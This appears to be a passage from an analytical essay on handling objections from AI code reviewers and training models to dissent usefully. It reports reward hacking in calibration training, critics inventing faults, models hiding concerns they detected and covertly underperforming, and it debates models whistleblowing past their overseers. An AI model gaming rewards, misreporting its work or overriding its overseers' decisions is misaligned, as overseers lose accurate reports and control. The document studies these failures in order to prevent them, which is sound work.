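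### Adapting the procedure to AI advisers

A written reason is the easiest part to copy, but it is weaker evidence of serious concern when a model writes it. An engineer spends days writing nine pages, which few people would do over a passing doubt. A model writes nine pages in a minute, so the company should ignore the length and ask for one claim that somebody can test.

The reply to the objection should come from somebody outside the majority, such as an engineer who neither wrote the change nor approved it, because a model that approved the change would be defending its own verdict. The reply has to address the reason given for the objection, since "four reviewers approved" only repeats the vote. American whistleblowers can comment on an agency's findings before the Special Counsel sends them to the President and Congress. The company can likewise show the reply to the objecting model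 and ask which part of its objection is still unanswered.

The company can't afford a panel for every objection. If three engineers each spend two days on a case at $800 a day, the review costs $4,800. A good first check of a lone objection is worth roughly $6,100, which is close to that cost, but another check is worth far less after a $500 test has found nothing. If a different model examines the change and also objects, however, the chance of a fault rises to about 8.5%. A panel that would find 90% of faults and raise no false alarms would then save the company about $33,000 compared with cancelling the release.

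The objection log should record the decision, the reasons for it and what happened later. The NRC's summaries show how a panel ruled, but a ruling doesn't show whether the objection was correct. If the panel rejects an objection and the fault appears six months later, somebody has to update the entry.

The procedure also needs a final step that everybody knows in advance. An employee who loses an appeal eventually stops, if only because continuing is tiring and risky, but a model will argue the same objection again whenever somebody asks, and a new copy will have no record that the objection was rejected. The company should name the person whose decision is final, set a deadline that fits the release schedule, and reopen a case only for new evidence, such as a failed test or a document the panel never saw.

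## Training models to object usefully

The quality of the objections limits how well any procedure for handling dissent can work. Developers can improve those objections through training, mostly by choosing what to reward. A badly chosen reward can produce a model that approves everything, or one that calls half of all correct programs faulty.

### What to train for

Each property of a useful objection needs a measure before anyone can reward it.

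| Property | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| It catches faults that the other advisers miss | Catch rate on faulty changes that the rest of the panel approved |
| It is rarely false | False-objection rate on sound changes |
| It names a reason that somebody can check | Share of objections whose stated fault a test or an engineer confirms |
| It comes with a calibrated probability | Brier score on cases with known outcomes |
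| The adviser withdraws it when someone answers it, and only then | Share withdrawn after a sound reply, compared with the share withdrawn after an empty one |

Recent models are already good at giving reasons for their objections. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, 216 of 232 reviews that rejected a patch included a reproduction, such as an input and the wrong output it produced. But in another 163 reviews, the models named a specific functional concern and passed the patch anyway, so an overseer who saw only the verdicts would have missed those concerns.

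### Rewards that discourage objections

Suppose a developer gives a reviewer one point whenever its verdict matches the majority of the five-member payment panel. A lone objection then scores nothing, even when it is right. If the other four reviewers err independently, a reviewer that approves every change scores about 990 points per 1,000 changes, while one that checks each change as accurately as the other four do scores about 945.

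Rewarding a model for users' approval has a similar effect if users rate a review before anyone knows whether there is a fault. Four in five of a payment reviewer's objections are false, and each one delays somebody's work. A review that misses a fault gets a good rating because nobody has noticed the fault yet. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) warned of this second problem in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They didn't simply ask people to rate critiques of ordinary answers, because raters may not spot important issues that a critique missed, and a critique's style also affects their preferences.

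Models can also approve too readily when nothing rewards them for finding errors. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) trained a model to judge its own solutions. After learning only from worked examples, the model marked 4% of its answers as wrong, although 29% were. A reward for accurate critiques raised the share it marked wrong to 21%. Telling models not to withhold dissent also helps, as Mansuri and colleagues found, but an instruction can't give a model a skill it didn't learn in training.

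### A reward with a threshold

In the simplest reward for objections, approving earns nothing, a correct objection earns *B* and a false one costs *C*. If the model thinks that a fault has probability *p*, objecting earns on average

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*,

which is greater than zero when

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

With *B* = 9 and *C* = 1, the threshold is 10%. A model that estimates a 20% chance of a fault gains one point on average by objecting, and one that estimates a 5% chance loses half a point.

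The same rule applies to questions that a model may decline to answer. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which a right answer scores 1, declining scores 0 and a wrong answer loses *t* / (1 − *t*). Answering then raises the model's expected score only if its confidence is above *t*. For a threshold of 10%, the penalty is 1/9, which gives the same 9 to 1 ratio of reward to penalty.

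The developer should base *B* and *C* on what the overseer does after an objection. A fault in the payment software costs $1 million, a check that finds 80% of faults costs $500, and cancelling a release costs $50,000.

| What an objection leads to | A false objection costs | A correct one saves, on average | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A check | $500 | $799,500 | 0.06% |
| Cancelling the release | $50,000 | $950,000 | 5% |

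These are the same thresholds as for the overseer's own decisions. A reward of 9 to 1 would suit a company that loses $100,000 by cancelling.

The first row's threshold of 0.06% is too low for a single reviewer to use. A payment reviewer misses 40% of faults, so on its evidence alone, a change it approves still has a 0.85% chance of a fault. If it applied that threshold, it would object to every change, and its verdicts would carry no information. The other reviewers' approvals lower the probability, but this reviewer hasn't seen them. The company could set a higher threshold to allow for this, but it would do better to train the reviewer to state a probability, then apply the threshold after combining all the reviews.

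The right penalty for a false objection also depends on the share of faulty cases in the training data. Evidence that implies a 10% probability of a fault when 2% of changes are faulty implies an 84% probability when half of them are. A developer who trains on a half-faulty set, and wants a reviewer that objects when the probability exceeds 10% in real use, should penalise a false objection about 5.4 times as heavily as a correct one is rewarded. Keeping *B* = 9 and *C* = 1 would produce a reviewer that objects whenever the real probability exceeds about 0.2%.

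### Rewarding honest probabilities

A *proper scoring rule* gives forecasters their best average score when they state the probability they believe. The Brier score is one example. If a fault has probability *p* and the reviewer states *q*, the expected score, where lower is better, is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The reviewer can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when *q* equals *p*. If the probability is 10%, stating 10% scores 0.09 on average and stating 60% scores 0.34. Exaggerating a doubt to get attention therefore worsens the reviewer's average score, and so does playing it down.

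The incentive to examine each change is weak when faults are rare. On the payment changes, 2% of which are faulty, a reviewer that always answers "2%" gets a Brier score of 0.0196 (lower is better). A reviewer that examines each change, catching 60% of faults and wrongly flagging 5% of sound changes, scores 0.0176 if it then states the correct probability. If half the changes were faulty, always answering "50%" would score 0.25 and examining each change would score 0.16, a difference more than 40 times as large. It therefore makes sense to train on a set with a high share of faulty cases and then convert the reviewer's probabilities to the real base rate.

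### Training models to state their confidence

Reinforcement learning scores many of a model's answers and trains the model to produce more answers like the higher-scoring ones. When the score depends only on whether an answer is right, a lucky guess gets the same score as an answer the model knew, and models tend to become overconfident.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence after each answer and changed the reward to

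1 − (*q* − 1)² for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one,

which is one point for being right, minus the Brier score. A model whose answer is right with probability *p*, and which states that probability, earns *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*² on average. Because *p*² rises with *p*, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

The point for being right is essential because, with the Brier score alone, a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. When Tan and colleagues trained a small Qwen model this way, its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four sets of questions. Some models answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

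Including the point but doubling the weight of the Brier score caused a subtler failure. The average reward for an honest answer is then *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative when *p* is below 50%, so the model does better by giving up on hard questions. On one set, accuracy fell from 21% to 10% on the hardest questions and from 63% to 53% on the easiest.

A payment reviewer can cheat like this when it states confidence in its own verdict, because it chooses that verdict. It can't choose whether a change is faulty, so developers should instead train reviewers on the probability they give of a fault.

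Damani and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 questions, many of which lacked a paragraph needed for the answer. Their reward reduced the calibration error, roughly the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, to 0.03, compared with 0.37 after ordinary training that scores answers only as right or wrong. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 62.1% with their reward and 63.0% with ordinary training. The stated confidence also became informative, since a right answer got a higher confidence than a wrong one about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

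On six other sets of questions, the error was 0.21 with the new reward, 0.46 with ordinary training and 0.40 for the untrained model. Much of the improvement carried over to unfamiliar questions, but the model was far less well calibrated on them than on familiar ones. Later work has kept the same basic reward. *RL-ARC* (2026), for example, also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

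### Training critics on planted errors

A developer who wants to reward a critic for finding faults needs cases where the faults are known. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each one. The programmers tried to choose bugs that an existing AI critic missed in at least one of three attempts. The programmers then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers trained a model called CriticGPT to write critiques that would rank highly.

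CriticGPT caught substantially more of the bugs inserted into code than experienced contractors did. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred model-written critiques to human-written ones in 63% of cases. Longer critiques caught more bugs but also contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints. People working with CriticGPT invented fewer problems than CriticGPT did alone.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) addressed the problem of invented faults. The researchers trained a model to grade mathematical proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1 and to list the faults it found. At first the reward depended only on how close the grade was to an expert's, so the model could earn the full reward for grading a bad proof correctly while listing faults that weren't there.

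The researchers then trained a second model to check whether the listed faults existed and justified the grade, and multiplied the original reward by the second model's score. A correct grade with invented reasons now earned little or nothing. The average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grades stayed just as accurate. However, the second model measured that quality, and the first model was trained on its scores, so part of the rise may reflect the second model's mistakes.

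Shao and colleagues later used these two models to label new proofs, with a rule that lets a minority of critiques set the grade. They generated many separate critiques of each proof, and the second model checked those that gave the lowest grade. If enough of them passed, the proof received that grade, however many other critiques had praised it. This works because checking a stated fault is easier than finding one. In the last two rounds of training, the rule replaced human labelling completely.

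For code, a developer can replace the second model with a test. *ExecuCritic* (2026) rewards a critic based on the results of running the program, and reports no sign that the critic learned to cheat. The method needs a runnable test for every training task, which rules out many judgments an overseer cares about, such as whether a design will be hard to maintain.

Models trained on planted errors may also learn the wrong lessons. *BugPilot* (2025) compared bugs that AI agents inserted on purpose with bugs they introduced by accident while adding features. A model trained to repair the accidental ones did 2% better with half as many training examples. The models were trained to repair bugs, so the result only suggests that reviewers would benefit in the same way.

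### Anti-Consensus Preference Optimization

Training can also improve the judge that decides between a majority and a dissenter. AgentAuditor, the method that compares lines of reasoning at the point where they part, includes a training procedure called Anti-Consensus Preference Optimization. It trains the auditing model and leaves the advisers unchanged. Yang and colleagues describe these steps:

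1. Have several models answer questions with known answers, and keep the cases where some were right and others wrong.
2. Find the first fork that separates a correct line of reasoning from an incorrect one.
3. Show the auditor the shared steps, the next few steps on each branch, and the number of models on each side.
4. Label the branch that leads to the right answer as preferred and the other as rejected.
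5. Vary the order of the branches, and balance the examples so that neither position nor popularity gives away the answer.
6. Train the auditor to prefer the correct branch more strongly than it did before.

The last step uses a standard method called direct preference optimization, which minimises

−log σ(β log(*π*(*w*) / *π*₀(*w*)) − β log(*π*(*l*) / *π*₀(*l*))).

Here *w* means choosing the correct branch and *l* means choosing the wrong one. *π* is the probability the auditor now assigns to a choice, and *π*₀ is the probability it assigned before training. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the auditor may move from its starting point. If β is 1 and training raises the probability of the correct choice from 40% to 60%, while the probability of the wrong choice falls from 60% to 40%, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.37.

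Despite its name, the method trains the auditor on cases with different levels of support for the correct answer, not only on cases where the majority was wrong. If the majority were wrong in every training case, the auditor could score perfectly by always choosing the less popular branch.

Yang and colleagues tested the trained auditor on two sets of factual questions, each answered by three models.

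| Method | MuSiQue: correct | TriviaQA: correct |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 29.8% | 59.9% |
| Plain AI judge | 30.5% | 58.5% |
| AgentAuditor without training | 32.3% | 60.9% |
| AgentAuditor with training | 34.2% | 63.4% |

Training added about two percentage points on each set. On TriviaQA, the plain judge rescued more of the correct minority answers than the trained auditor did (53% versus 48%), but it still lowered accuracy because it overturned too many correct majorities. The trained auditor overruled the majority about half as often, and 39% of its reversals led to a correct answer, compared with 30% for the judge.

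In 83% of the MuSiQue cases that the majority got wrong, none of the three models had the right answer. Developers can reduce those errors only by improving the advisers.

### Inventing faults for pay

In *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026), two small coding models learned to judge short Python functions, half of which contained a planted bug. On a buggy program, the answer "correct" always earned a fixed reward, as if the tests had missed the bug. The answer "buggy" earned a larger reward, but only if the model supplied an input that made the program fail. The table compares the reward for answering "correct" with the average reward for reporting a bug, given how often each model could find such an input before training.

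| Pay for reporting a bug, relative to answering "correct" | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.95 times | Both models almost completely stopped reporting bugs |
| 2 times | The models called 79% and 78% of correct programs correct, compared with 80% and 74% before training |
| 3 times | They caught 93% and 87% of the bugs, but called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct |

At the highest reward, the first model was only 1.7 times as likely to object to a buggy program as to a correct one. The ratio for a payment reviewer is 12.

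Calling a correct program buggy always earned zero reward. The model did so anyway because training on one program also changes its answers on others. The threshold formula omits this effect because it is based on the assumption that a model judges each case separately. When Bottman and Oblomkov trained the first model only on buggy programs, within 30 steps it no longer called any correct program correct. These results come from one training run per model, so the exact point at which the reward becomes too large is uncertain.

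Rewarding objections only when their reasons were confirmed helped models keep objecting. In logic puzzles, the researchers compared this reward with one given to objections at random, matched to the checked reward's average rate at the start of training. In nine paired runs, the reward was initially slightly too low to sustain objections. All nine models rewarded at random stopped objecting, while five of the nine rewarded for confirmed reasons continued, because their reasons improved and so brought more reward. Starting with a large reward and cutting it once the model's reasons had improved also worked better than using a small reward throughout.

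The models that had stopped objecting to false claims in the puzzles still distinguished those claims from true ones in their internal activity, so their approvals didn't reflect information they had. Similarly, researchers could still detect the original reasoning of the conforming models.

To test whether a model invents faults, a developer needs sound cases as well as faulty ones. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), five AI reviewers of hardware designs each caught at least 110 of 114 bugs and nearly always identified the bug correctly, so a test with only faulty designs would have made them look almost perfect. But the study's main finding is that such reviewers routinely reject correct designs.

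Somebody also has to check any faults the critic reports that were not planted. In his test with 150 planted errors, Song counted every other finding as false, even if it was a genuine defect. A developer who used that count as a reward would penalize a critic for finding genuine unplanted defects, which are its most valuable discoveries.

Finally, the developer should compare results with and without the critic. *The Critic Can Hurt* (2026) recommends this after finding that an AI critic can make an automated search for machine-learning models worse. The search tolerated random mistakes by the critic, but not mistakes that kept pushing it in the same direction.

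### Paying only the lone objector

Awarding *B* only when nobody else objects is a bad idea, even though the most valuable objections catch what others miss, because it discourages reviewers from reporting typical faults. If each of the other four payment reviewers independently catches a typical fault 60% of the time, they will all miss it 2.6% of the time. With *B* = 9, a reviewer that is certain of the fault would earn only 0.23 points on average by objecting. If a false objection still loses one point, the reviewer should object only when it is more than 81% sure, instead of 10%. For an obscure fault that each of the others would flag only 5% of the time, the threshold would be 12%.

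The reviewer would therefore keep quiet about ordinary faults and concentrate on unusual ones. If the developer trained all five reviewers this way, each would leave the obvious faults to the others.

It is safer to give every correct objection full reward and choose the training cases carefully. The developer can draw more cases from changes that the existing panel approved, as long as many of those changes are sound. Otherwise the reviewer could learn to object whenever the panel approves.

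To test whether a reviewer stays silent about faults it expects other advisers to report, the developer can show it the same faulty changes with and without a note that another adviser has already objected. The reviewer should catch at least as many faults with the note as without it. If the reviewers never see one another's verdicts, the developer can instead check whether training lowered the catch rate on easy faults that nearly every adviser finds.

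### Withdrawing an objection

An objector should give up its objection when somebody answers it, but not merely because somebody replies. *ReCrit* (2026) trains a model that revises its answers with a reward that depends on both the first answer and the second:

| First answer | Second answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Large |
| Right | Right | Small |
| Wrong | Wrong | Small penalty |
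| Right | Wrong | Large penalty |

A developer could train a payment reviewer in the same way, by replying to its correct and mistaken objections and rewarding it for ending with the right verdict. But the reward depends only on the verdicts, so the reviewer could earn it by guessing which of its objections were weak to begin with. A test should pair the same mistaken objection with different replies. If the reviewer withdraws the objection as readily when told "four reviewers approved" as when shown that the code is safe, it hasn't learned to weigh the reply.

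### Moving to another panel

A reviewer trained to complement one panel of advisers learns which faults those advisers miss. If the company replaces two of them, the panel will miss different faults. The reviewer may then repeat what the new members already catch and overlook the faults they miss.

The evidence suggests that some skills carry over better than others. CriticGPT was trained on code, but it also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless, and most of those tasks didn't involve code. The calibration that Damani and colleagues achieved carried over only partly. Neither result shows whether these skills carry over when the panel changes.

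The developer should keep at least one panel out of the training and test the reviewer on faults that panel missed. If the reviewer catches 20 of 40 faults missed by the training panel but only 5 of 40 missed by the held-out panel, it has mostly learned the training panel's weaknesses.

A second test is to change details that shouldn't matter. Yang and colleagues shuffled the branches they showed to their trained auditor. Its accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on both question sets, but 12% of its decisions changed on MuSiQue and 6% on TriviaQA.

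### Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules on disagreement

Developers also publish documents that describe how a model should behave when it disagrees with an instruction. Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) in training its Claude models. The January 2026 version tells Claude to express disagreement by raising concerns in the conversation, suggesting alternatives, asking for further authorisation or declining to take part. It rules out deception, sabotage and resistance to being shut down.

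Claude may decline a task without giving its reasons, but it should be open about not helping. A passage that thezvi quotes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* calls this the stance of a "transparent conscientious objector within the conversation". If Claude helps, it should do its best or say where it is falling short, rather than secretly doing worse work. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Offers Moral AI Solution With 'Claude's Constitution'*, Claude may refuse harmful requests even from Anthropic.

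This openness matters to a company that keeps an objection log. If a payment reviewer declines to judge a change, the company can record the verdict as missing. If the reviewer secretly does a careless review, the company will count the result as a real approval or objection and misjudge the reviewer's accuracy.

The constitution lets Claude report concerns outside the chain of responsibility through a channel set up by someone with the authority to do so. It says reporting severe misconduct to outsiders without permission could be justified in principle, after other options have failed. For now, though, it asks Claude to rule this out, because Claude's judgment isn't good enough yet, mistakes could do serious harm, and society has no arrangements for handling such reports.

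OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) uses a chain of command to determine whose instructions a model should follow when they conflict. The October 2025 version lets a model voice concerns but forbids it to enforce law or morality on its own, for example by whistleblowing. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, and that it does not want models to pursue this goal autonomously. Both documents describe intended behaviour, which OpenAI states its models do not yet fully follow.

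### Should models object only through authorised channels?

The main argument for the restriction is that serious wrongdoing is rare and models handle many tasks, so even an accurate model could make mostly false reports. If a model handled ten million tasks and one in 10,000 involved serious wrongdoing, there would be 1,000 real cases. A model that reported 90% of those and only 0.1% of the innocent ones would make 900 correct reports and about 10,000 false ones. The police or a newspaper would have to investigate them all, though only about one in twelve would be correct. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so many similar reports would add little evidence. Anyone who can plant a forged document in the model's files could also cause it to accuse an innocent person.

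A commenter on *Claude's new constitution*, an online discussion, gives another reason to keep models' goals simple. If a developer gives a model complicated goals of its own, a refusal to cooperate is no longer a clear warning that something has gone wrong, because the developer can't easily tell a principled objection from a training failure.

The argument against letting a model object only to its overseer is that the overseer may be responsible for the problem. Managers overruled the objection to the Challenger launch and never passed it on. The law protects people who report outside their organisation partly because internal channels can fail like this. If an overseer is stealing, a model under this restriction could not report it to anyone else, and the same rule would apply to every copy of the model in every company.

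A company can partly answer this objection by authorising a second recipient in advance, such as an auditor or a board member who doesn't report to the overseer. The reviewers could send that person any objection about the overseer's own conduct, and the software could keep a copy that the overseer can't delete. False reports would then reach somebody who can check them privately. This fails if the whole company is corrupt, and in that case the restriction does real harm. It still seems worth keeping for now, because an outsider who receives a model's accusation usually has no record of how often that model is right.
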